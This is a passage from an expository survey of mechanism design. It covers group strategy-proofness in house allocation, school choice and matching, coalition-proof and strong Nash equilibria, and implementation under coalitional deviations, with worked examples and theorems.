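Additional requirements narrow the family further. Svensson showed in 1999 that serial dictatorships are the only strongly group strategy-proof rules that do not depend on the names of the objects. Feng and Coreno consider pairs of participants with identical rankings, one of whom must get the better object. They show that a rule must be a serial dictatorship if it is strategy-proof, never leaves unused an object that somebody would prefer to their own, and always favours the same member of each such pair. Top trading cycles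 fails the last condition because, when the owners of a and b have identical rankings with one of those objects at the top, whoever owns that object keeps it.

Feng and Coreno also consider a weaker requirement, which lets the choice of favoured member depend on other people's reports but not on the ranking the pair shares. The strongly group strategy-proof rules that meet it and leave no object unused that someone prefers to their own are the *sequential dictatorships*, in which earlier assignments may determine who chooses next.

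### What singles out top trading cycles?

If participants own houses from the start, a rule should be *individually rational*, meaning that nobody ends up with a house they like less than their own. Ma proved in 1994 that top trading cycles is the only individually rational, efficient and strategy-proof rule. Because top trading cycles is also group strategy-proof, any rule with these three properties resists manipulation by groups.

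*Balanced House Allocation* (2021) derives nearly the same rule from a fairness condition. A rule is balanced if every participant gets their first choice at the same number of preference profiles, and the same is true for their second choice, third choice and so on. The only balanced, efficient and strongly group strategy-proof rules are essentially top trading cycles in which each participant starts with one house. With three participants, there is one more class, in which all three are brokers.

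Ma's theorem does not hold when some houses are identical. Klaus constructs a rule for five participants, three with one type of house and two with another, that is individually rational, efficient and strongly group strategy-proof. Top trading cycles sometimes gives participants different types of house than this rule does, no matter how it breaks ties.

Doi, Ikeda and Nakamura (2026), in *Obvious Group Manipulations and Top Trading Cycles*, ask which rules qualify if a rule need only prevent manipulations that a group can recognise without knowing the outsiders' reports. As in voting, a manipulation is obvious if it improves the group's best or worst possible outcomes, but here an improvement requires only that one member gains and none loses.

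Suppose three participants own houses 1, 2 and 3, respectively. From best to worst, participant 1 ranks the houses 2, 1, 3, participant 2 ranks them 1, 3, 2, and participant 3 ranks them 2, 3, 1. A rule could let participant 1 keep house 1 and have participants 2 and 3 swap. This is efficient and individually rational, but participants 1 and 2 would both rather swap with each other.

Participants 1 and 2 can guarantee that they swap houses if participant 2 reports the ranking 1, 2, 3. Individual rationality then allows each of them only their own house or the other's. If the rule is also *pair efficient*, meaning that no two participants would both gain by exchanging their assignments, it must let them swap, whatever participant 3 reports. The misreport prevents an outcome that is worse for both.

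Doi and colleagues prove that top trading cycles is the only individually rational and pair efficient rule that is immune to obvious group manipulation. Every individually rational and pair efficient rule is immune to obvious manipulation by individuals, so requiring only individual immunity would not rule any of them out. The characterisation also holds if, instead of being pair efficient, the rule only has to produce every allocation at some preference profile.

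### Bundles and roommates

Root and Ahn's paper on constrained allocation also covers problems with other limits on who can receive what. It begins with two people whose favourite assignments, $x$ for person 1 and $y$ for person 2, are incompatible. If a rule is efficient and strategy-proof, one person gets their favourite and the other gets the assignment they most prefer among those compatible with it. Which person gets their favourite depends only on $x$ and $y$.

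Suppose person 1 wins at $(x,y)$ and person 2 wins at $(x,y')$, where $y'$ is also incompatible with $x$. If person 2 likes $y$ best and $y'$ second best, person 2 can gain by claiming to like $y'$ best. The same person must therefore win at any two incompatible pairs that share an assignment, and so at every pair in a chain where each pair shares an assignment with the next.

When each person gets one house, the only incompatible pairs are those where both want the same house. No two of these share an assignment, so each house can have a different winner, who is in effect its owner. If people can receive two houses, a chain links these pairs:

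$$(\{a\},\{a\})\;\to\;(\{a\},\{a,b\})\;\to\;(\{b\},\{a,b\})\;\to\;(\{b\},\{b\}).$$

Whoever wins a must also win b, and one person always comes first. Voting is similar because two voters must share one outcome, so any pair of different favourites is incompatible. With three or more alternatives, all these pairs are linked, which gives the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem for two voters.

For larger groups, a rule is efficient and strongly group strategy-proof if and only if it treats every pair this way when everyone else's reports are held fixed. Root and Ahn use this result to show that when participants may receive two or more objects, only sequential dictatorships have both properties.

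The same is true when an even number of students have to share rooms in pairs. Suppose that, among four students, students 3 and 4 are each other's first choice. If student 1 chooses first and prefers student 3, the rule separates students 3 and 4. Takamiya had already shown in 2013 that no efficient and strongly group strategy-proof rule can guarantee to match two people who are each other's first choice.

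### Deferred acceptance

Schools often give some students priority, for example because they live nearby. An assignment is *stable* if no student prefers another school that has a free seat or has admitted somebody with lower priority. Gale and Shapley's *deferred acceptance* rule of 1962 finds such an assignment:

1. Every student applies to the school they like best among those that have not rejected them.
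2. Each school provisionally keeps the applicants with the highest priority, up to its capacity, and rejects the rest.
3. Rejected students apply to their next choice, and the process continues until there are no more rejections.

Dubins and Freedman proved in 1981 that the rule is weakly group strategy-proof for students. To see why, suppose that each school has one seat, that every student gets a place, and that a coalition's lie makes all its members better off. Call every student who gains from the lie a gainer, whether or not they belong to the coalition. The proof shows that some student $m$ who is not a gainer prefers a school $s$ to the place they get after the lie, and that $s$ ranks $m$ above the student it admits after the lie.

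If the lie gives some gainer a school that a non-gainer would get under truthful reports, then $s$ is that school and $m$ is that non-gainer. Under truthful reports, the gainer applies to $s$ and loses to $m$. Under the lie, $m$ has to accept something worse.

Otherwise the gainers only exchange schools among themselves. Suppose students apply one at a time, which does not affect the result, and consider the last application by any gainer when everyone is truthful. The school $s$ that receives it has already had an application from $w$, the gainer it admits after the lie. It therefore holds some student $m$, whom it now rejects. This $m$ cannot be a gainer, because a gainer would have to apply again. So $s$ must already have rejected $w$, whom it ranks below $m$. And $m$ prefers $s$ to their truthful assignment, which is at least as good as what they get after the lie.

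In both cases $m$ is outside the coalition and reports truthfully, so after the lie $m$ would have applied to $s$ before accepting a worse school. But $s$ would not have rejected $m$ for somebody it ranks lower. This contradiction proves the theorem.

The strong version fails. Suppose schools a, b and c have one seat each, and school c's priorities can be anything.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
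| Student 1 | b | a | c |
| Student 2 | a | b | c |
| Student 3 | a | c | b |
| School a | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| School b | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Student 1 applies to school b, while students 2 and 3 both apply to school a, which rejects student 2. Student 2 then applies to b, which rejects student 1. Student 1 applies to a, which rejects student 3, and student 3 ends up at c. Students 1 and 2 get their second choices, a and b. If student 3 instead ranks c first, nobody is rejected. Student 3 still gets c, and the other two get their first choices.

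In *Local Priority Mechanisms*, Root and Ahn describe rules that start from everyone's first choice and, whenever these choices are incompatible, require particular people to move down their lists. Such a rule is strongly group strategy-proof if it meets two conditions. First, if several people have to move down and only some have done so, the rest must still move down. Second, someone who will have to move down later cannot change who else must do so by moving down early. Deferred acceptance meets the first condition but not the second. Student 3's application to school a sets off a chain of rejections that ends with student 3's own, so student 3 can spare the other two students by giving up on school a at once.

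Top trading cycles would avoid the problem. If student 1 owns the seat at a and student 2 owns the seat at b, where each has the highest priority, they swap seats and student 3 gets c. But this assignment is unstable, because student 3 prefers a to c and has higher priority at a than student 2, who now has that seat.

Ergin showed in 2002 that deferred acceptance, which always produces a stable matching, is also strongly group strategy-proof exactly when the schools' priorities contain no *cycle*. The same condition makes it efficient for students. With one seat per school, priorities contain a cycle if some school ranks i above j and j above k, while another ranks k above i. In the example, school a ranks 1 above 3 and 3 above 2, while school b ranks 2 above 1. Students 1 and 2 would like to exchange their places, but student 3's priority prevents it. With more seats, a cycle matters only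 if there is enough competition for them. The condition allows little difference between schools' priorities. For example, there is no cycle if every school ranks student 3 last and the schools differ only over the order of 1 and 2.

### When both sides have preferences

So far, a school's priorities have been part of the rule. Hospitals choosing among doctors, however, have preferences of their own and may misreport them. Roth proved in 1982 that in this setting, no rule that always produces a stable matching is strategy-proof for both sides.

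Suppose doctor 1 prefers hospital A and doctor 2 prefers hospital B, while A prefers doctor 2 and B prefers doctor 1. Everyone prefers their second choice to being unmatched. There are two stable matchings, one that gives both doctors their first choice and one that gives both hospitals theirs. If the rule picks the doctors' favourite, hospital A can claim that doctor 1 is unacceptable, which leaves the hospitals' favourite as the only stable matching. If the rule picks the hospitals' favourite, doctor 1 can get the doctors' favourite instead by claiming that hospital B is unacceptable.

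When doctors apply, deferred acceptance is group strategy-proof for them in the weak sense of Dubins and Freedman, but hospitals can still gain by coordinating. Gale and Sotomayor showed in 1985 that the hospitals can always obtain the stable matching they like best if each declares unacceptable every doctor it likes less than the one it would get in that matching.

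## Which joint deviations hold together without enforcement?

Most of the results so far assume that coalition members submit the misreports they agreed on. But if Anna and Ben agree to propose a meeting from 12:00 to 17:00, Ben can do better by proposing 10:00 to 17:00 instead. The median start then moves back to 10:00, and he gets exactly the meeting he wants. Anna gets a worse meeting than if both had been honest, so she would be unwise to rely on the agreement. To find which agreements hold without enforcement, we need to treat reporting as a game and ask which strategy profiles are equilibria.

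### Two definitions

Let $u_i(x)$ be the payoff of player $i$ when the players choose the strategy profile $x$. Aumann proposed in 1959 to call $x$ a *strong Nash equilibrium* if there is no coalition $C$ with alternative strategies $y_C$ such that

$$u_i(y_C,x_{-C})\;>\;u_i(x)\quad\text{for every } i\in C.$$

The prisoner's dilemma has no such equilibrium. In the version below, each cell lists player 1's payoff, then player 2's.

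| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. It is not a strong Nash equilibrium, because both players would gain by cooperating. But an agreement to cooperate would not last, since each player would then gain by defecting.

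Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston (1987), in *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I*, consider players who can talk freely but cannot make binding commitments. Their *coalition-proof Nash equilibrium* has a recursive definition, which starts with one player and works up to larger groups:

1. In a game with one player, a strategy is coalition-proof if it maximises that player's payoff.
2. In a game with more players, a profile $x$ is *self-enforcing* if it passes a test for every coalition $C$ smaller than the whole group. Hold the outsiders to their part of $x$, and consider the game that remains among the members of $C$. Their part of $x$ must be coalition-proof in that smaller game.
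3. A profile is coalition-proof if it is self-enforcing and no other self-enforcing profile is strictly better for everyone.

With two players, the only smaller coalitions are individuals, so the self-enforcing profiles are the Nash equilibria. A Nash equilibrium is coalition-proof if no other Nash equilibrium is better for both players. Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma is coalition-proof because it is the only Nash equilibrium.

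### The recursion with three players

In the earlier club election with a quota of two votes, let voter 1 be the one who likes candidates a and b, voter 2 the one who likes b and c, and voter 3 the one who likes a and c. All three would rather everyone cast a blank ballot than everyone vote honestly, which admits all three candidates. If all three plan to cast blank ballots, none of them would deviate alone.

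But two voters would jointly deviate from the three blank ballots. Suppose voter 3 hands in a blank ballot. Voters 1 and 2 both like b and can admit b if they both vote for b. Neither would then want to withdraw their vote, because b would lose the seat. Since this pair's deviation is self-enforcing, the three voters' agreement to hand in blank ballots is not self-enforcing.

Now suppose voter 3 votes honestly for a and c. Voters 1 and 2 both prefer admitting b alone to admitting all three, and they could bring this about by agreeing to vote only for b. But voter 1 could then add a vote for a, who already has voter 3's vote and would get in too. Voter 2 could do the same for c. The agreement is not self-enforcing, so it does not count against honest voting.

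Honest voting is coalition-proof here. Each candidate has two supporters, who can admit that candidate together and would have no reason to back out. Every self-enforcing profile therefore admits all three candidates, and none is better than honest voting.

### When do strong equilibria exist?

In a strong Nash equilibrium, no coalition can deviate in a way that makes all its members better off. Such equilibria often do not exist. *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2026) attributes this to the fact that a player can belong to several coalitions with conflicting aims.

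Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium if players may randomise, but randomising rarely produces a strong one. A player who randomises in equilibrium is indifferent between the actions they use, so they can shift the probabilities to help somebody else without making themselves worse off. If two players do this for each other, both usually gain. The main exceptions are games in which the players' interests are exactly opposed. *Strong Nash equilibria and mixed strategies* (Braggion, Gatti and colleagues, 2015) proves that games with a strong equilibrium in which anybody randomises have measure zero among all games of a given size. The result holds even if the equilibrium only has to resist deviations by individuals and pairs. Deciding whether a game has a strong equilibrium is NP-complete, but for nearly all two-player games, checking the profiles without randomisation is enough.

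In 2014, Nessah and Tian gave sufficient conditions for games with continuous strategies to have a profile that is stable against coalitional deviations. Strategy sets must be compact and convex, and payoffs continuous and concave. The most important condition is *coalition consistency*. It fixes a set of weights for each coalition and requires that, for every profile $x$, there is a single profile $z$ in which each coalition's part maximises the weighted sum of its members' payoffs while outsiders play $x$. A fixed-point argument then yields a profile at which every coalition is already maximising its weighted sum, so no coalition can make all its members better off.

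The condition fails in a game where two players can each contribute up to 1 to a common cause. Each contribution lowers the giver's payoff by its amount and raises the other player's payoff by twice that amount. Each player acting alone would give nothing, but any weighted sum of the two payoffs is highest when at least one player gives the full 1.

Strong equilibria also exist in some congestion games, in which a resource such as a road becomes worse for each user as others join. Holzman and Law-Yone studied in 1997 which of these games have them. In the simplest case, each driver picks one of several parallel roads, and every Nash equilibrium is strong. Suppose a group of drivers leaves a Nash equilibrium by changing roads, and every member gets a shorter trip. If some road now has more drivers, at least one member has moved there. Their trip takes at least as long as if they had moved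 alone, which would not have shortened it, so they have not gained. If no road has more drivers, every road has as many as before. The members have then only exchanged places, so their total travel time is unchanged and they cannot all have gained.

### Shared coins and absent outsiders

Coalition-proof equilibria always exist with two players, but not with three. In *Coalition-Proof Equilibrium*, Moreno and Wooders (1996) give an example in which three players each choose heads or tails. If all three choices match, players 1 and 2 win a penny each and player 3 loses two. Otherwise, player 3 wins two pennies and the others lose one each.

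In one Nash equilibrium, players 1 and 2 choose heads and player 3 chooses tails. Players 1 and 2 can both switch to tails and win a penny each, and neither would then want to deviate, since a penny is the most they can get. The equilibrium with heads and tails reversed fails in the same way. In the only other Nash equilibrium, all three toss their own coins, and players 1 and 2 each lose half a penny on average. If they both choose heads instead, they break even on average, and again neither can do better alone. So no Nash equilibrium of this game is coalition-proof.

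Players 1 and 2 need to match each other without becoming predictable, which they can do by sharing one coin toss. Bernheim and colleagues' definition excludes this because it requires players to randomise independently. Moreno and Wooders allow *correlated strategies*, in which a mediator draws a whole profile at random and privately tells each player their part. A coalition deviates by passing its members' instructions, unread, to its own mediator, who replaces them. In the coin game, it is coalition-proof for players 1 and 2 to follow a shared toss while player 3 tosses separately. Everyone then breaks even on average, and no coalition can improve on this.

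Correlation can also upset an equilibrium. Suppose two firms consider entering a market that has room for only one. If one enters, it earns 1 and the other loses 1. If both enter, each loses 2, and if neither does, each gets 0. In one coalition-proof Nash equilibrium, each firm enters with probability ½ and expects to lose ½. But if the firms toss one coin to decide which of them enters, each expects to break even, and neither can gain by ignoring the result.

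It also matters when players can agree to deviate. Moreno and Wooders let coalitions agree before anyone learns their instructions, while Einy and Peleg let them agree only afterwards. Under Einy and Peleg's definition, a player who learns that following their instruction will give them the highest possible payoff refuses to join, so some plans survive that both players would have replaced before learning their instructions.

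Even with correlation, a coalition-proof equilibrium may not exist. In an example that Moreno and Wooders take from Einy and Peleg, three players in effect each choose a partner. If two choose each other, they share 5 and the third player gets nothing. Otherwise, all three get nothing.

| Partners | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
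| 1 and 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

If player 1 expects the least under a correlated strategy from which no player can gain by deviating alone, player 1 expects at most 5/3, because the three players share at most 5. Players 1 and 3 can then both do better by agreeing to choose each other, which gives them 2 and 3 respectively. Player 3 cannot do any better than this. Player 1 could switch to player 2, but that option was already available under the original strategy and was worth at most 5/3. The agreement is therefore self-enforcing, and by symmetry the same argument works whichever player expects the least.

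This example also shows a weakness in the definition. After players 1 and 3 have agreed, player 2 has nothing and would partner with player 1 for a payoff of 2, which would raise player 1's payoff to 3. But the recursion only covers further deviations among members of the deviating coalition. It leaves out new agreements with outsiders and outsiders' own responses, such as player 3 changing sides in the coin game. Some deviations that count as self-enforcing may therefore be as fragile as the agreement to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma.

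Moreno and Wooders give a sufficient condition for a coalition-proof profile to exist. If one of the profiles that survive repeated elimination of strictly dominated strategies is at least as good for every player as all the other surviving profiles, it is coalition-proof. A group cannot base a self-enforcing deviation on an eliminated strategy, because the member who had to play it would switch to a better one.

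Liu and colleagues allow coalitions to gain by deviating, but look for the correlated strategy that minimises the largest average gain per member that any coalition can get. Such a strategy always exists. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the players can toss a coin to decide whether both cooperate or both defect. A player who deviates by always defecting gains ½ on average, and so does each player if both deviate by always cooperating. No other correlated strategy brings the larger of these two gains below ½.

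### Credible lies

Honest reporting in a mechanism is coalition-proof if no group can gain from a joint lie that its members would stick to. Peleg and Sudhölter (1999), in *Single-peakedness and coalition-proofness*, prove that honest reporting is coalition-proof under all median rules in several dimensions, although groups can manipulate many of these rules. Their result includes club elections with any fixed quota of votes.

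In a club election, suppose that a joint lie produces a result every voter prefers to the honest one. The lie must change the result for at least one candidate, and some group that lied about this candidate could gain by voting honestly on them and reversing the change. Take the smallest group that could gain this way on any candidate. If its members vote honestly on every candidate, they gain on that one. The result for each other candidate either stays the same or changes in a way they all like, since otherwise a smaller group could have gained. The group cannot include every voter, because every voter prefers the lie's result to the honest one. With the outsiders' ballots fixed, the members face a smaller election of the same kind, in which honesty is coalition-proof by induction. Their return to honesty is therefore a self-enforcing deviation from the lie.

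Two voters had to act together to break up the plan to cast three blank ballots, but members of a coalition may find it hard to arrange a second joint deviation. Barberà, Berga and Moreno (2017), in *Immunity to credible deviations from the truth*, therefore require immunity only to credible joint lies, meaning those that no single member can gain by abandoning. A rule meets this requirement exactly when truth-telling is what Peleg and Sudhölter call a strong coalition-proof equilibrium. *Strengthening Nash Equilibria* (2023) uses essentially the same condition under the name *semi-strong Nash equilibrium*.

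Immunity is much harder to get than coalition-proofness. With more than three voters, the only immune quotas in a club election are one vote and unanimity. If one vote is enough, any voter can admit a candidate they like, so a credible lie cannot keep out anyone whom some voter likes. It can only add candidates whom nobody likes. Under unanimity, any voter can likewise keep out a candidate they dislike.

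When a candidate needs more than one vote but fewer than all, a coalition can arrange its votes so that no member can change the result alone. Suppose two of four voters like only a and the other two like only b. If candidates need two votes, honest ballots admit both. If all four voters would rather admit nobody, they can submit blank ballots, and no one can then admit a candidate alone. If candidates need three votes, honest ballots admit nobody. If all four would rather admit both, they can all vote for both, and each candidate will still be admitted if one voter withdraws support.

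Barberà and colleagues find that, with more than three participants, a median rule in several dimensions can prevent credible joint lies only if, in all dimensions but one, it keeps to a fixed default unless everyone wants to move away from it in the same direction. With three participants and only two dimensions, the rule cannot have the slack that a credible joint lie needs, which is why Anna and Ben's agreement did not hold. Barberà and colleagues add that a designer need not regret every credible lie. The three blank ballots, for example, spare all the voters an outcome they dislike.

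### When honesty is strictly better

Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanisms do not even make honesty coalition-proof. In the earlier cost-sharing example, two users value a connection at 5, and both pay less if both bid 7. If one goes back to bidding 5, that user still pays 2, so neither gains by breaking the agreement. Truthful bidding is a dominant strategy in these mechanisms, but often only weakly, so a user may lose nothing by sticking to an agreement to lie.

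*Strategy-proof Budgeting via a VCG-like Mechanism* (Wagner and Meir, 2023) removes such ties. In its model, a community chooses a tax per person and divides the resulting budget among public goods such as schools and parks. The mechanism picks the decision that maximises total welfare according to the reports. It also sets payments so that each person's final welfare equals the group's total welfare, based on their own true preferences and the others' reported ones, minus an amount they cannot influence. Since people may not value money linearly, the mechanism uses each person's preferred tax to calculate how much a payment would hurt them.

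The decision depends only on the average of the reports. In one example with two goods, the average weights are 0.4 and 0.6, and the mechanism splits the budget in the same proportions. Under Wagner and Meir's assumptions, which ensure that every good receives some money, different averages always lead to different decisions. A person who lies alone therefore moves the decision away from the only one that is best for them and ends up strictly worse off, whatever the others report.

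Groups can still gain by lying together, as in other Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanisms, but each member would gain even more by reporting truthfully while the others lie. Wagner and Meir call a mechanism *one-step coalition-proof* if, in every joint manipulation, at least one member would gain by changing their report. That gain can be small. Payoffs are nearly flat around an optimum, so a member who exaggerates only slightly loses very little by sticking to the agreed lie, and a small favour from the others could be enough to keep the coalition together.

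## What can a designer achieve if groups may leave an equilibrium?

Most of the mechanisms so far ask participants for their preferences and work as intended only if they answer honestly. A designer can instead set up any game and judge it only by its outcomes. Suppose the participants know one another's preferences but the designer does not. A *social choice rule* specifies one or more acceptable outcomes for each profile of preferences. A game *implements* the rule if, at every profile, its equilibrium outcomes are exactly the acceptable ones.

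The benchmark is Maskin's theorem for Nash equilibrium, where only individuals deviate. A game can implement only rules that are Maskin monotonic, which means that they keep accepting an outcome if preferences change without anyone newly ranking another outcome above it. Such a change makes no new deviation profitable, so the equilibrium that produced the outcome survives. Top trading cycles is monotonic. With at least three participants, a monotonic rule can be implemented if it also has *no veto power*, meaning that it accepts any outcome that all participants, or all but one, like best.

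### Groups upset good equilibria as well as bad ones

Maskin (1978), in *Implementation and Strong Nash Equilibrium*, asks which rules a game can implement if groups can deviate too, so that only strong Nash equilibria count. Group deviations sometimes help the designer by ruling out unwanted equilibria. Suppose two people get a unless both vote for b, and the designer wants b exactly when both prefer it. When both prefer b, voting for a is still a Nash equilibrium, because neither can change the result alone. It is not a strong Nash equilibrium, because they can switch their votes to b together.

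More often, groups upset equilibria that the designer needs. Maskin proves that if there are at least three outcomes and participants may rank them in any order, no game can implement, in strong Nash equilibrium, a rule that satisfies no veto power. This problem does not arise with two outcomes. For example, an ordinary vote among three people implements majority rule.

Monotonicity remains necessary, for the same reason as before. Hayashi, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Behavioral strong implementation*, point out that in economic environments monotonicity alone characterises the rules a designer can implement in Nash equilibrium, so allowing for coalitions cannot enlarge that set.

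That conclusion assumes rational participants. Hayashi and colleagues also consider people who share a long-term goal but can resist only a few temptations at a time. A designer can achieve the goal with a game in which each person controls only a few outcomes. But all the participants together control every outcome. If groups can deviate, the participants therefore face more temptations than they can resist, and no game achieves the goal.

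### What each coalition can reach

Dutta and Sen, in *Implementation under strong equilibrium*, gave the first complete characterisation of the implementable rules in 1991. The main requirements follow from what coalitions can reach. Suppose a strong Nash equilibrium produces the outcome $a$ when preferences are $R$. Let $O_S(a,R)$ be the set of outcomes that coalition $S$ can reach while everyone else keeps to this equilibrium. A game can implement the rule only if these sets meet three requirements:

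- Under $R$, every outcome in $O_S(a,R)$ is no better than $a$ for at least one member of $S$. For the coalition of all participants, the set contains every outcome the game can produce.
- If preferences change to $R'$ and the same sets still give no coalition a reason to leave, the rule accepts $a$ at $R'$ too.
- The sets fit together. Suppose the members of $S$ play their part of the equilibrium for $a$ at $R$, and the others, $T$, play theirs for $b$ at $R'$. The result must lie in both $O_T(a,R)$ and $O_S(b,R')$, so these sets must overlap. If no coalition wants to leave the result, the rule must accept it.

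One rule that passes the test protects a status quo $q$. It accepts every outcome that nobody likes less than $q$ and that is efficient, meaning no other outcome is better for everyone. Maskin's game for this rule asks each participant to name an outcome. If they all name the same outcome, the game selects it. Otherwise, it selects $q$.

When everyone names $a$, any smaller group can reach only $a$ and $q$. No such group wants to leave, because nobody prefers $q$ to $a$, and the whole group does not want to leave, because $a$ is efficient. If preferences change but $a$ is still efficient and still nobody prefers $q$ to it, the rule still accepts $a$. If participants name different outcomes, the result is $q$, which lies in all the sets. If no coalition wants to leave $q$, then $q$ is efficient and the rule accepts it.

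Maskin also proves that, when people may hold any preferences, no other implementable rule protects everyone's status quo. The argument is short if preferences are strict. Take an efficient outcome $a$ that everyone prefers to $q$, and move $q$ up to just below $a$ in every ranking. Any third outcome that nobody ranks below $q$ would now be better than $a$ for everyone, which is impossible because $a$ is efficient. The rule cannot accept $q$ either, because everyone would leave it for $a$. So it must accept $a$. Moving $q$ back down moves no outcome above $a$, so by monotonicity the rule accepts $a$ at the original preferences.

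The rule that accepts every efficient outcome is monotonic and has no veto power, so with three participants a game can implement it in Nash equilibrium. But the rule fails when groups may leave an equilibrium. The counterexample uses two profiles, with rankings listed from best to worst.

| | Participant 1 | Participant 2 | Participant 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile $R$ | x, y, z | y, z, x | z, x, y |
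| Profile $R'$ | x, y, z | z, x, y | z, x, y |

At $R$, the outcome x is efficient, but participants 2 and 3 both prefer z, so they must be unable to reach z from the equilibrium for x. At $R'$, the outcome z is efficient but is participant 1's worst, so participant 1 must be unable to reach anything else from the equilibrium for z. If participant 1 plays their part of the equilibrium for x while participants 2 and 3 play theirs for z, the result must both be z and not be z, so no game can implement the rule.

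The same argument proves Maskin's impossibility theorem for three participants and three outcomes. Any rule must accept some outcome at $R$, and two participants prefer another outcome to whichever one it accepts. If the rule satisfies no veto power, it must accept that other outcome when those two like it best and the third likes it least.

Hayashi and colleagues note that the complete characterisations are not intuitive and can be hard to check. Savva (2018), in *Strong implementation with partially honest individuals*, describes a simpler sufficient condition that Korpela found in 2013. The rule must accept only efficient outcomes, and there must be an outcome that everyone always likes least and the rule never accepts. Also, if the rule accepts $a$ under preferences $R$, it must accept $b$ under preferences $R'$ whenever, for each participant, every outcome ranked no higher than $a$ under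 $R$ is ranked no higher than $b$ under $R'$. The rule that accepts all stable matchings meets these requirements if everyone would rather have any partner than none.

Savva uses Korpela's game, in which each participant announces an outcome, a preference profile and a whole number, and may raise a flag:

1. If nobody raises a flag and all announce the same profile and the same outcome, acceptable at that profile, that outcome happens.
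2. If some raise flags and the others still agree on such an outcome and profile, the flag-raiser with the highest number gets the outcome they named, provided that at least one flag-raiser finds it no better than the agreed outcome under the announced profile. Otherwise the agreed outcome happens.
3. If everyone raises a flag, the participant with the highest number chooses freely.
4. In all other cases, the outcome that everyone likes least happens.

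The second rule gives each group the largest set of outcomes that the first of the three requirements allows. Savva then assumes that participants are honest whenever lying gains them nothing. Anyone who announces a false profile could instead announce the true one, raise a flag and name a higher number, and get the same outcome, so no equilibrium contains a false profile. The designer can then implement two rules that cannot be implemented without this assumption: the men's favourite stable matching and the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the participants' gains.

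Critics regard such number contests as artificial, since a participant can always name a higher number. *Correlated equilibrium implementation* (Banerjee, Chen and Sun, 2025) avoids them with a finite game that uses payments to implement any monotonic rule with one acceptable outcome per profile. In the paper's simulations, a buyer and a seller who adjust their behaviour to past regrets converge to the desired trade. But the game only has to withstand deviations by individuals.

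### When the designer does not know who can cooperate

A game that works when groups can coordinate may fail when they cannot. If three participants in the status quo game each name a different outcome, none of them can change the result alone, so the status quo is a Nash equilibrium outcome even if all three prefer something else.

Suh (1997), in *Double implementation in Nash and strong Nash equilibria*, considers a designer who does not know which groups can cooperate. *Double implementation* requires the Nash equilibrium outcomes and the strong Nash equilibrium outcomes each to be exactly the acceptable ones. The mechanism then works whichever groups can cooperate. Each acceptable outcome has an equilibrium that no group can gain by leaving. If only some groups can cooperate, any equilibrium is still a Nash equilibrium, so its outcome is acceptable.

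Suh gives a necessary and sufficient condition for double implementation. The condition is hard to apply directly, but Suh later provided a procedure for checking it in *An algorithm for verifying double implementability in Nash and strong Nash equilibria* (2002). In *Double implementation by a simple game form in the commons problem*, Shin and Suh (1997) identify solutions that a designer can doubly implement by letting users of a common resource announce quantities.

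A mechanism that doubly implements a rule also implements it in coalition-proof equilibrium, because every strong Nash equilibrium is coalition-proof and every coalition-proof equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium. If the designer requires only coalition-proofness, groups can upset fewer equilibria, which makes acceptable outcomes easier to support but unwanted ones harder to remove. The two-person vote on b still works, since an agreement to vote for b is self-enforcing.

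In general, however, the weaker notion of coalition-proof equilibrium does not restore what the designer loses under strong equilibrium. Le Breton and Zaporozhets report that in 1987 Bernheim and Whinston reached conclusions for this notion similar to Maskin's. But *Core implementation in modified strong and coalition proof Nash equilibria* (1992) shows that a designer can implement a version of the core in cooperative games where groups that merge can achieve at least what they could separately.

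### Do groups need rights of their own?

A designer can assign rights to coalitions instead of designing strategies. In a *rights structure*, each state has an outcome, and the designer decides which coalitions may move from one state to another. A state is an equilibrium if no coalition may move from it to a state whose outcome all its members prefer.

Koray and Yildiz showed in 2018 that, with strict preferences, a designer who can implement a rule in this way can do so by giving rights only to individuals. Each state can pair an outcome with a preference profile at which the rule selects it. The designer then lets each participant move only to outcomes that are no better for them under that profile. Nobody wants to move if the profile matches the participants' true preferences. If it doesn't, and the rule would not select the outcome under their true preferences, monotonicity ensures that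 somebody prefers an outcome they are allowed to move to.

*Do coalitions matter in designing institutions?* (Korpela, Lombardi and Vartiainen, 2020) shows that groups matter if rights can depend only on the current outcome. Rights are often like this in practice. For example, what a married person may do depends on whom they are married to now, not on how they came to be married.

Suppose three voters choose between x and y by majority. The designer cannot give any single voter the right to replace x with y, because that voter might prefer y while the other two prefer x. But the designer can give this right to every pair of voters. If the majority prefers x, every pair includes someone who will refuse to replace it, and if the majority prefers y, some pair will agree to the change.

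More generally, the designer can let a coalition move from x to y only if, at every profile where x is acceptable, at least one member does not prefer y. Korpela and colleagues prove that such rights implement a rule exactly when two conditions hold. The rule must accept any outcome that everyone likes best, and whenever an outcome is acceptable at some profile but not at the current one, some coalition must be willing and allowed to leave it. The set of stable matchings meets both conditions, because the designer can let anyone leave their partner and let any man and woman marry each other.

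A list of rights can also implement the rule that accepts every efficient outcome, although no game implements it in strong Nash equilibrium. The designer requires everyone's consent to every move. Unlike a game, a list of rights does not have to produce a result when participants play their parts of different equilibria.

### Why a robust public-good mechanism must count votes

A mechanism that does not assume participants know one another's preferences should work whatever they believe about each other. *Robustly Coalition-Proof Incentive Mechanisms for Public Good Provision are Voting Mechanisms* (Bierbrauer and Hellwig, 2015) applies this requirement to public goods and adds that no group can profit by coordinating its reports. Group members cannot pay one another, and a deviation counts only if no member loses, at least one gains, and no member or subgroup would abandon it.

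Suppose ten residents decide whether to build a pool that costs 40, split equally at 4 each. Each resident values it at 0, 3 or 10, so building is efficient if the values add up to at least 40. As in cost sharing, groups can manipulate a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, and here they can do so in two ways. One is to understate their values. If three residents value the pool at 10 and seven at 3, the total is 51, so the mechanism builds the pool and charges everyone 4. The seven who value it at 3 each lose 1. If they all report 0 instead, the reported total falls to 30, the town does not build the pool, and nobody pays.

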